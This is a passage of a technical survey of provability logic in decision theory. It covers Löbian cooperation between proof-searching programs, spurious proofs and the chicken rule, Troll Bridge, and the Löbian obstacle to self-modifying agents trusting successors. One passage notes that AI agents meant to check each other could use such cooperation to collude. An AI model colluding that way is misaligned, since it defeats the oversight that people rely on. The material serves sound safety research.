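The two programs do not have to be copies. Let A mean that the first cooperates and B that the second does. Then PA proves □A → B and □B → A. Together these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), so A ∧ B follows by Löb's theorem. This works even if the programs are written in different programming languages or search for proofs in different theories. According to Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot could use PA+1 and the other PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The second FairBot would not be safe, however, because it would cooperate with a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, and that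 program always defects.

FairBot gives up a point by cooperating with CooperateBot, which would have cooperated anyway. Barasz and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, since almost anything can count as a CooperateBot. For example, a cold virus "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse, but people don't feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot. We can work out its play on the ladder. Each entry below is the first program's move.

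| Match | Rung 0 | Rung 1 | Rung 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot or PrudentBot | C | C | C |

The last column shows what the programs actually do. On rung 0, PA is inconsistent, so every search succeeds and FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot. PA can prove only what is true on every rung, so it cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can prove this, because its extra axiom excludes rung 0. If PrudentBot used PA for both proofs, it could not prove that its copy defects against DefectBot, and the two copies would defect against each other.

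PrudentBot's test against a third program is necessary. If a program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with that program. A program that checks only whether it can prove that its opponent cooperates therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

### Proofs of limited length

A program that runs has to stop searching at some point. Let FairBotₖ be the version that checks only proofs of at most k symbols. One might expect two copies to defect, because each seems to need a proof about a search for proofs of length k, and such a proof might itself be longer than k. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem that shows otherwise. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k symbols, and let φ(k) be a statement about the number k. If the theory proves

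□ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for all sufficiently large k,

then for all sufficiently large k, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.

The proof fits because it establishes facts about the search without carrying it out. The theory proves the general statement once, in a fixed number of symbols. Applying it to a particular k adds only the symbols needed to write k, and a million takes just twenty binary digits. The rest of Löb's argument also lengthens the proof, but this added length grows much more slowly than k. So when k is large enough, both copies find the proof and cooperate.

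No one knows how large k must be. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem and suggests first finding the smallest k at which two specific programs cooperate in a weak proof system.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026) proved the bounded theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof step. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. Critch had assumed that a theory can verify one of its own proofs in a number of symbols proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough for the theorem. They also confirmed that FairBotₖ, which they call DupocBot, defects against DefectBot for every k and cooperates with CooperateBot and with itself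 once k is large enough. A. M. Berns had already formalized the programs with unlimited searches.

The Lean work also corrects a published example. In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, the other player defects", and they stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. It actually defects against every opponent. The sentence it tries to prove is equivalent to "I defect or the other player defects", which follows from "I defect". A proof that the program defects would therefore make it defect, so by bounded Löb it does. The program was meant to detect hostile opponents, but the proof it finds is about its own behavior. Such proofs cause more trouble for agents that use them to choose an action.

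### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter way to prove cooperation. His lemma states that if a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, it also proves x.

1. x → (□x → x), by logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from 1 by necessitation and closure.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the assumption.
4. □x → x, from 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from 4 by necessitation.
6. x, from 3 and 5.

The proof uses neither positive introspection nor an extra sentence from the diagonal lemma. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that it works in every normal modal logic, meaning every logic with necessitation and closure. A reader's comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives an even shorter argument with possible worlds. Suppose x is false at some world. By the assumption, □(□x → x) is false there too, so an arrow leads to a second world where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false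 at the second world, the same reasoning gives an arrow from there to a third world where x is false. But □x is true at the second world, so x must also be true at the third, which is a contradiction.

This requires a stronger assumption than Löb's. In the patient's case, the cure would have to work if she merely came to believe that her confidence would make it work.

We can write this condition into a program's code. Suppose each of three programs cooperates if and only if it proves □E → E, where E means that all three cooperate. Then □(□E → E) → E, so all three cooperate by Payor's lemma. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads □E → E as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that the group cooperates if it can verify that it does. Each program therefore cooperates if and only if it proves that the group is trustworthy. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* estimates that this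 approach is about three times as efficient as using Löb's theorem, measured by the length and complexity of the proofs.

One commenter worried that such a program would also cooperate if it proved that E is unprovable, since □E → E would then be trivially true. With unlimited searches, Gödel's second theorem rules this out, because a consistent theory cannot prove that anything is unprovable. More generally, if a program proves □E → E, then E is provable by Löb's theorem, and if the theory is sound, everyone cooperates. With Payor's lemma, the proof that the programs cooperate doesn't need Löb's theorem, but this argument for their safety still does.

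### How much depends on the code

FairBot was designed to avoid the fragility of programs that cooperate only with their copies, and its behavior is indeed unaffected by differences in formatting and programming language. Barasz and colleagues prove that the behavior of programs of its kind depends only on the modal formulas that define them. But a small change to the formula can reverse the outcome. The mirror image of FairBotₖ defects if it proves that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. For large k, it defects against itself by the same argument with the two actions exchanged, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBotₖ's.

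Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when FairBotₖ plays its mirror image, which cooperates by default. In their proof system, exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The two programs' proof searches therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs take opposite actions. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while its mirror image cooperates. FairBotₖ gains three points and its mirror image loses one.

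Limits on proof length cause a deeper difficulty, because a program may need to prove that another program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that such a proof can be longer than the search allows. AntiBot searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proved statement would be false. So AntiBot defects, and "AntiBot defects against itself" is true but has no proof of at most k symbols. This sentence is similar to the knower sentence, but it concerns proofs of bounded length.

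The outcome of some matches therefore depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that a theory has no contradiction of a given length. One program in the study cooperates with everyone except the exact mirror image of FairBotₖ, which it recognizes by searching for a proof that the two codes are identical. Against FairBotₖ this search fails, so the program cooperates. But FairBotₖ can cooperate in return only if it proves within k symbols that the search failed, and nobody knows whether such a proof exists. Whether two copies of a bounded PrudentBot cooperate depends on the same problem, if each uses the same limit for both of its proofs. An unbounded PrudentBot could use PA+1 to show that a search in PA fails, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that when searches are bounded, the only option is to raise the limit.

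All these programs also need to read their opponent's code. Barasz and colleagues describe a perfectly reliable exchange of code as notably artificial. Duclaux and colleagues tested what happens when each program has only partial information about its opponent, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (its exact identity). Each program cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full information. When the required probability was 0.8 and the information was about behavior, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 0.47 on the scale, but full cooperation became possible at 0.48. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only with complete information. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation as a danger because AI agents that are supposed to check each other could use it to collude.

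In practice, programmers may not use proofs. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many programs cooperated if their opponent's code contained a string meaning "I will cooperate with you". He doubts this quite makes sense, but thinks it can be better than nothing for a program that cannot do much computation.

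Simulation is a more serious alternative. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) compares FairBot-like programs with one that usually runs its opponent's code and copies the result, but with a small probability cooperates without running it. Two such programs eventually stop simulating each other and cooperate. Levine reports that proponents consider simulation more robust than proofs based on Löb's theorem. It needs no proof search, but the program will sometimes cooperate with DefectBot.

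## Deciding by proving what one's own action would bring about

An agent can decide by looking for proofs about its own action, as well as about its opponent's as FairBot does. Let A be the agent's action and U the agent's payoff. The program that computes U contains the agent's own program, and the agent can read the code of both. For each action a, the agent looks for a proof in PA of a sentence of the form A = a → U = u, or "if I do a, the payoff is u". It then takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

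This design comes from work on updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses as if it were settling what its decision algorithm does wherever that algorithm runs. This is attractive because the agent does not first have to locate itself in the world. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, apply the design to a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. PA can prove that the two programs act alike, so the agent proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, and it cooperates. However, the design has trouble with a much easier choice.

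### Five dollars or ten

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The payoff program returns 5 if A = 5 and 10 if A = 10, where A is the agent's action. Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove both facts from the code, so the agent should take the ten.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how the agent can take the five-dollar bill instead of the ten. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It uses an oracle to check whether PA proves a given sentence, so no search runs forever. Suppose the agent tries 5 first for the five-dollar bill and 0 first for the ten-dollar bill.

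1. PA proves A = 5 → U = 5, so the agent records 5 for the five-dollar bill.
2. Suppose PA proves A = 5. Then it also proves A ≠ 10.
3. In classical logic, a conditional with a false first half is true. So PA proves A = 10 → U = 0.
4. The agent tries 0 first for the ten-dollar bill, so it records 0.
5. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five.

This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □(A = 5) → A = 5. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A = 5. If PA is sound, meaning that it proves no falsehoods, the agent takes the five.

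Every step of the proof is valid. "If I take the ten, I get 0" and "If I take the ten, I get 10" are both true because the agent does not take the ten, but the agent never gets to the second. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such a proof spurious and points out that more thinking does not correct the error. The agent acts on the proof, and its action makes the first conditional true.

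Step 4 works only if PA can prove what order the agent searches in. Otherwise, PA could prove that a proof exists but not that the agent will find it before a proof of some other payoff. Benson-Tilsen concludes that it is dangerous for an agent of this kind to know its own search order.

Searching for short proofs first avoids spurious proofs in this example, because the honest proofs are very short, but it can fail when honest proofs are long. In Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the payoff program runs a long calculation before it returns 10. An honest proof about the ten-dollar bill has to follow that calculation to the end, while a spurious proof can skip it, so an agent that prefers short proofs may find the spurious one first. If the calculation ended in 0 instead, the agent could correctly take the five because of a spurious proof.

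Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do does not reliably help either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects turning right to go badly, because it would be malfunctioning. An agent that always turns left for this reason has learned nothing about what lies to the right.

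### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair, which Slepnev (2011) set out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before the agent compares payoffs, it checks, for each action a, whether PA proves A ≠ a. If it finds such a proof, it takes action a immediately. Nesov and Slepnev call this playing chicken with the universe, and others call it the chicken rule.

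If PA is sound, it cannot rule out any action of an agent that follows this rule. Suppose PA proved A ≠ a for some action, and let a be the first such action the agent checks. The agent would then do a, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

Slepnev originally wrote that PA would be inconsistent in this case, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader's comment. PA may be unable to confirm what an agent with an oracle does, so it could prove A ≠ a without also proving A = a. For an agent that runs on an ordinary computer and checks only proofs up to some length, PA's consistency is enough to rule this case out. The agent's run is a finite calculation, so if the agent found a proof of A ≠ a and did a, PA could verify the run and would prove both A = a and A ≠ a. PA can still prove what such an agent will do, but every such proof is too long for the agent to find before it acts.

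The rule also gets rid of the spurious payoffs. PA proves A = 10 → U = 10, so if it also proved A = 10 → U = 0, it would prove A ≠ 10, which we have just excluded. The agent therefore finds only the true payoffs and takes the ten.

Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000. A perfect predictor has put $1,000,000 in a second box if the agent will take only that box, and nothing if it will take both. In his version, the predictor runs the agent's program to make the prediction. The agent proves that taking only the second box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so it takes only the second.

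Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of his type have no real alternative to the rule of taking any action they prove they won't take. An agent doesn't need this as a separate rule if it starts by checking, for every action, whether it can prove that the action yields the highest possible payoff. If it had ruled out an action, it could also prove that the action yields that payoff, and so would take it. He shows that this is the only search order that guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs are. But he does not much like the rule, because the agent seems to be undermining its own self-knowledge, and he is unsure whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep it.

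The chicken rule also protects only an agent's reasoning about its own actions, so it doesn't help the agent judge what another agent should have done. Soares and Fallenstein use a proof-searching program to find the best action for a different program, one that always chooses Low. The payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. Because PA proves that this program never chooses Medium, it also proves that if the program chooses Medium, the payoff is 3. If the search considers Medium before High, it recommends Medium.

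### Troll Bridge

Demski, in *Troll Bridge*, presents a problem in which the repair itself causes the error. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the purely logical version, the bad reason is an inconsistent logic:

- crossing pays −10 if PA is inconsistent;
- crossing pays 10 if PA is consistent;
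- not crossing pays 0.

Let c mean that the agent crosses. The agent first checks whether PA proves ¬c, and if so, it crosses. If not, it checks whether PA proves c, and if so, it stays. If PA proves neither, the agent compares the proven payoffs.

1. Suppose PA proves c → U = −10, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. Staying pays 0, so the agent did not cross to get −10. Perhaps PA proved ¬c and the chicken rule applied. Or the agent found a proof that crossing pays more than −10. But then PA proves two different payoffs for crossing, and so it proves ¬c in this case too.
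3. PA can verify that the agent crosses whenever PA proves ¬c. So PA also proves c, which makes it inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U = −10.

PA can formalize this argument, so it proves that if c → U = −10 is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves c → U = −10. The agent compares −10 with 0 and stays where it is, although PA is consistent and the bridge would have held.

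The ladder model of provability logic shows what went wrong. Its highest rungs show what actually happens, as they do for the programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Rung | What the agent finds | What it does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a proof that it will not cross | crosses | −10 |
| 1 | a proof that it will cross | stays | 0 |
| 2 and above | crossing pays −10, staying pays 0 | stays | 0 |

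The agent crosses only on rung 0, where its logic, PA, is inconsistent and the troll punishes crossing. The chicken rule was supposed to keep crossing possible so that the agent could evaluate it sensibly, but it keeps crossing possible only on that rung.

In this version, Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, because the agent reasons as though crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not object to the decision itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that PA is consistent, and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe.

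A reader replied that the reasoning sounds sane in plain words: if I crossed, I would have proved my own consistency, so I would be inconsistent, so I had better not cross. Demski answers that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before calling it insane. Otherwise she might avoid a good move because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because she always avoids it.

In a second version, the decision is wrong too. The agent now assigns probabilities, is certain of whatever PA proves, and chooses the action with the higher expected payoff. Its chicken rule is to cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. The Löb argument works as before, so the agent is certain that crossing ends in an explosion. It would refuse to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a point in an explosion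 and gain ten points by crossing safely. The calculation ignores how unlikely the agent considers the troll's condition.

The problem remains even if the agent sometimes crosses at random to learn from experience. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes random exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that learn. Demski's troll therefore blows up the bridge when the agent crosses in order to explore. He reports that one such learning agent may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 points each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

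The examples depend on details of the agent's code, and changing the agent's default action can break the proof. Demski replies that one can change the troll to match. An agent that reasons a little loosely might also miss the proof and cross, but it would then lose money if it became better at logic. Demski concludes that we need the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but that the rule allows another kind of bad proof.

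### Blaming the word "if"

All these arguments use the material conditional, which is true whenever its first half is false. A reader's comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the whole problem to this. An agent asking what would happen if it took the ten needs a counterfactual "if", but the proof search uses the material one.

Soares and Fallenstein draw a similar conclusion. In a deterministic world, an agent's program has only one possible output, so asking what would happen if it did something else means asking about a logical impossibility. They call conditionals with impossible premises counterpossibles. People seem to understand some of them. For example, we can imagine how internet encryption would fail if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, and this would still make sense if someone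 proved that some of these problems are not easy to solve. But Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that would suit decision-making, and they were not certain that one exists.

The best-developed theory of counterfactuals is causal. To find out what an action would lead to, we draw a graph of causes and effects, cut the action off from its own causes, set its value and trace the effects. This settles the five-and-ten problem, because setting the action to "take the ten" yields 10 whatever the agent knows about itself. But it loses mutual cooperation between exact copies, the result that made proof search attractive. When an agent faces its copy, the method changes the agent's action but not the copy's. If the copy cooperates with probability p, the agent expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects, and so does the copy.

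One could instead set the output of the algorithm, so that every copy changes with it. Soares and Fallenstein point out that we would then need to know which other logical facts change. An exact copy is easy to handle, at least if we can recognize it when it is written in a different programming language. It is less clear what should happen to an opponent that acts on an imperfect model of the agent.

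Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested judging a conditional by its proof, and ignoring "if P, then Q" when the quickest way to prove it is to refute P. Slepnev answered that small changes to the formal system can make some proofs longer than others, so any guarantee would depend on details of the proof search that nobody knows how to describe in general. Scott Garrabrant later made a more careful conjecture about proof length and counterfactuals, and Troll Bridge began as an argument against it. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a version in which one action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and the other action yields 5. Demski regards counterfactuals based on proof length as a generalized chicken rule that fails in the same way.

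*a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* offers a different diagnosis, that an option's value should not include anything we infer from having chosen it. This fits Troll Bridge well, since the agent infers from its crossing that its logic has failed. But an agent facing its copy also infers from its own choice what the copy will do, and that inference makes cooperation worthwhile. An adequate theory would have to keep the inference about the copy while dropping the one in Troll Bridge. None of these proposals does so in general, and Demski allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, in which case we would have to accept that agents are vulnerable to it.

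### Can a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

The chicken rule prevents an agent from knowing what it will do before it acts. Some philosophers think that no one can know this while still deliberating. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends a weak and a strong version of this claim. On the weak version, an agent must regard each of its options as seriously possible while it is choosing between them. On the strong version, it should not even assign them probabilities.

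Levi's argument uses bets. Suppose someone offers an agent a bet that pays $1 if it takes the ten-dollar bill rather than the five. It prefers the ten anyway, so it can accept the bet at any price up to $1, take the ten and collect. If an agent's probabilities are the rates at which it will bet, its probability of taking the ten is 1. Taking the five is then no longer a serious possibility, so the agent has only one option left. Levi objects that principles of rational choice would then never rule anything out, because an irrational option would never be available. He does not call this incoherent.

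Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that betting rates for one's own actions do not exist. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs his argument with numbers. Suppose action A is worth 4 less to me than action B. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 gains me 5, which outweighs the 4 I lose by choosing A, so I take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but gains me only 2, so I refuse it. My willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain and not on the odds, so it doesn't reveal a probability.

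Rabinowicz replies that deciding to bet that I will do A is not the same as deciding to do A. The bet is attractive only if I am sure that I will do A. For that I must be certain of my own rationality, and under the weak thesis I cannot be. He makes a similar point against Levi. A driver stuck behind a slow car may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but if he has any doubt that he will swerve, he should not be willing to accelerate. Likewise, someone who is willing to bet on the ten and take it need not be willing to make the bet on its own.

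Levi answers that there is no room for such doubt, because the agent controls both the bet and the action and can choose them as a pair. An agent that considers the bet on its own is no longer deliberating about the bills. This answer is convincing about bets, but it supports the strong thesis only if probabilities must be expressed as betting rates. Without that assumption, we are left with the claim, shared by Levi and Spohn, that probabilities for one's own options are useless in deliberation.

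*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016) gives reasons to doubt even this much. While choosing a wine, Hájek can judge that he is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. Someone may also have a good idea of what an agent will choose and then discover that she is that agent, as Perry discovered that he was the shopper leaving a trail of sugar. It would be odd if she then lost her probabilities for the choice. And if an agent believes that its twin will choose as it does, the strong thesis implies that it can have no probability for the twin's choice either. This is a problem for an agent facing a copy of itself, because it has good reason to estimate what the copy will do.

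The philosopher James M. Joyce also holds that deliberating agents can have probabilities for their own actions, though he thinks these need not fit the evidence the agents had beforehand. Liu and Price, in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, argue that such disagreements are often about words. The strong thesis holds if a probability is defined as a disposition to bet, but it fails under a trivial extension of the model. They think Joyce's rejection of it depends on how he uses "intention", "prediction" and "belief".

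For a proof-searching agent, the question is less a matter of wording. The agent has its own source code and cannot stop drawing conclusions from that code just because it is deliberating. The five-and-ten agent violates the weak thesis, since PA proves that it will take the five, and this violation costs it five dollars. The example supports a version of Levi's view for agents that compare options using material conditionals, but it does not support the strong thesis, because the harm comes from certainty.

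### Predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves

Suppose a predictor tells an agent which of two bills it will take, and the agent always takes the other one. No announcement can be correct, even though the agent uses no randomness and the predictor may know everything about it. The predictor can still be right if it seals its prediction in an envelope instead of announcing it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell, 2019) considers the more general claim that if an agent is free to choose, its action will not always be predictable, even with full information about the agent and its situation and no randomness in how it decides.

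The contrary agent resembles the knower sentence, since the predictor's announcement is correct exactly when it is incorrect. The chicken rule makes an agent contrary only when PA proves that it will not take some action. The agent then takes that action, and otherwise it behaves normally. By contrast, if an agent does whatever the predictor announces, either announcement would be correct.

The philosopher David Velleman thinks intentions work like this second kind of announcement. On his view, intending to take the ten is believing that one will take it, where the belief helps cause the action. Before deciding, an agent is free to believe that she will take the five or the ten, since whichever she believes will come true.

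Löb's theorem makes this freedom hard to give to an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA. If PA proved both □(A = 5) → A = 5 and □(A = 10) → A = 10, it would prove both that the agent takes only the five and that it takes only the ten. In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves only the first implication, so the agent gets a self-fulfilling belief that it did not choose and would not have wanted. Velleman's agent avoids this if she can see that both beliefs would fulfil themselves and then adopt the better one. To do that, she must be able to avoid drawing some of the conclusions that a PA-based agent draws automatically.

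*Prediction and Decision* (2026) accepts that a decision gives us a view of our own future, but argues that this view rests on reasons for acting, not on evidence. In one example, neuroscientists who control a volunteer's thoughts through an implanted chip tell him they will send him for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them and predicts that he will go, but he has not decided to. Velleman could reply that the volunteer's belief is not an intention on his account either, because it does not cause the walk. The example still shows that an agent's theory of itself needs more than a list of its future actions to distinguish what the agent intends from what will merely happen to it.

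Logics of intention differ in how closely they tie intention to belief. A strong principle is that an agent who intends to do *a* believes it will do *a*. Michael Bratman, whose account of intention inspired the belief-desire-intention logics, accepted only the weaker principle that the agent does not believe it will not do *a*. For example, someone can intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that he is absent-minded and may cycle past it. Cohen and Levesque's definition is closer to the weaker principle, since their agent may give up a goal once it believes it will never achieve it.

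Under the weak principle, the five-and-ten agent cannot intend to take the ten, because it has proved that it won't. The chicken rule removes this obstacle, but it conflicts with the strong principle if belief is provability in PA. To intend to take the ten, the agent would first have to prove that it will do so. It could then prove that it will not take the five, and the rule would make it take the five.

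## Trusting one's own later decisions

An agent with a long task cannot make every decision at the start. The block-stacking robot may have to leave some choices until it has looked behind the dotted block, and it may want to improve its own program before making them. In both cases it has to judge now whether its later choices will be good. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Their agents take an action only if they can prove it is safe. Ideally, such an agent could approve a successor that applies the same test, and the design would repeat from one successor to the next like tiles across a floor, but Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this.

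### Approving a successor

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with two parts. A suggester, which nobody has to trust, proposes an action together with a proof that the action is at least as good as a fixed fallback. The proof is in some theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A verifier checks the proof. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. For the robot, the fallback might be to leave the blocks alone.

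Anyone who trusts T can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback. Suppose the agent considers rewriting itself as a successor of the same kind, with its own theory T′ and its own fallback. It has to prove in T that the rewrite is acceptable, and the natural proof is as follows.

1. The successor will either take an action that T′ proves to be at least as good as the successor's fallback, or take that fallback.
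2. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, then it is.
3. So whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its fallback.
4. Becoming the successor and then taking its fallback is at least as good as taking my own fallback now.
5. So becoming the successor is at least as good as my own fallback.

The agent can check premise 1 by reading the successor's code, if the code will run as written. Fallenstein and Soares allow for accidents by assigning a probability that the agent's program stops determining its behavior, and they count the payoff in that case too. Premise 4 is a claim about the world. It can fail, for instance if the rewrite drains the robot's battery, but it is reasonable for a small change that leaves the fallback unchanged.

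Premise 2 is the soundness schema for T′, limited to sentences about payoffs. If the successor keeps the agent's theory, T has to prove this schema about itself. By Löb's theorem, T can do so only if it already proves that no possible action is worse than the successor's fallback. A theory with its own full soundness schema as an axiom would be inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. It prevents the agent from approving, by this argument, even an exact copy of itself.

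If the agent knew what its successor would do, it would not need premise 2, because it could look for its own proof that the action was safe. But an agent usually wants a better successor because it cannot work out the best action itself. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which presents a technical report by Fallenstein and Soares, an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle, and reasoning that respects it Vingean reflection. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did not predict its moves, but they had good reason to believe that it would try to win because they knew how it searched through possible games. Under this principle, the successor's actions appear in a proof only inside quantifiers, as in "whatever the successor does",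 so premise 2 has to cover every action the successor might take.

### Accepting "provable" in place of "true"

An obvious remedy is to relax the test, so that an agent that may act on A may also act on "A is provable". In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) considers a machine M that builds an assistant that reasons in M's own theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, M can infer that A is provable, but not A. Without the relaxed test, M has to check the assistant's proof line by line, although it already knows the check will succeed. M can have the same problem with its own reasoning if it has a short proof that A is provable but the proof of A itself would be astronomically long.

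The relaxed test solves both of these problems, but Weaver describes two more that it leaves in place.

- M needs to know that A(n) holds for every number n, and it has proved that each instance is provable. It may still be unable to prove the general statement. For example, let A(n) mean that n does not code a proof of a contradiction. If n codes no such proof, a finite check establishes this. If n does, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. M's theory can therefore prove that every instance is provable, but the general statement is the theory's own consistency.
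- M has proved "A is true or A is provable", but neither half on its own. Either half would let it act, yet the disjunction does not.

Weaver's solution adds a predicate J, where Jφ means that φ is assertible, i.e. that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The main principle is φ → Jφ. Other principles govern how assertible sentences combine. For instance, if every instance of a general statement is assertible, so is the statement. Weaver leaves out the converse of the main principle, Jφ → φ, and gives up the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", for sentences that contain J.

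A last axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. The system can then prove, line by line, that every step in any of its own proofs is assertible. It therefore proves, in a single sentence, that all its theorems are assertible. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system proves □φ → Jφ rather than □φ → φ.

M now follows the rule that Jφ permits whatever φ permits. If M proves that A is provable, it derives JA and may act. From "A is true or A is provable", it derives "JA or JA", which is equivalent to JA. If M has proved that every instance A(n) is provable, then every instance is assertible, and so is the statement that A(n) holds for all n.

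The system can express a relative of the knower sentence, δ ↔ ¬Jδ.

1. Suppose δ. Then ¬Jδ, but φ → Jφ gives Jδ. This is a contradiction, so ¬δ.
2. By φ → Jφ again, J¬δ.

To derive a contradiction, we would need ¬Jδ, which is equivalent to δ. The missing principle Jδ → δ would give us ¬Jδ. Excluded middle would also let us conclude that a contradiction is assertible, because this follows from both Jδ and ¬Jδ.

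The drawback is that M acts on sentences it cannot prove outright. Weaver proves that if the theory he starts from is sound, no false sentence of arithmetic is provably assertible. Consistency is not enough, because if he starts from PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every other sentence is then assertible too, so M may take any action. M's designers therefore still need their own reasons for believing that its arithmetic is sound.

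Weaver's rule also does not cover a successor that acts for itself. M can assess an assistant's results one at a time, but before it activates a successor, it must approve all the successor's future judgments at once. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the second agent think but not act.

### What it costs to trust a successor that acts

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory T₁, T₂, T₃, … add the soundness schema for the theory before it. An agent that uses T₇ can prove premise 2 for a successor that uses T₆, which can do the same for a successor that uses T₅. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, this agent can rewrite itself only seven times. A robot that improved its program every day could do so for only a week, and each improvement would leave it with a weaker theory.

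A parametric version avoids the countdown by never fixing the agent's level. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed one, and Weaver builds another from assertibility. He adds an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, with axioms that make each constant 1 greater than the next. The first agent may act if it proves that its action will make the goal assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that "the goal is achieved" is preceded by κ₁ copies of "it is assertible that". The second agent's test uses κ₂ instead.

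1. The first agent knows that the second will act only on a proof that its action makes the goal assertible κ₂ times over.
2. Whatever is provable is assertible, which puts one more "it is assertible that" in front.
3. So activating the second agent makes the goal assertible κ₂ + 1 times over. Since κ₂ + 1 is κ₁, the first agent's test is met.

All the agents use the same theory, and the chain never has to stop. But no ordinary numbers fit the axioms, because an ordinary number can't be reduced by 1 forever. As with Gorbow's KT, the axioms are consistent because any finite set of them can be true together. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as a very large, unspecified number. He doubts the problem has a more standard solution unless we change what we ask of the agents.

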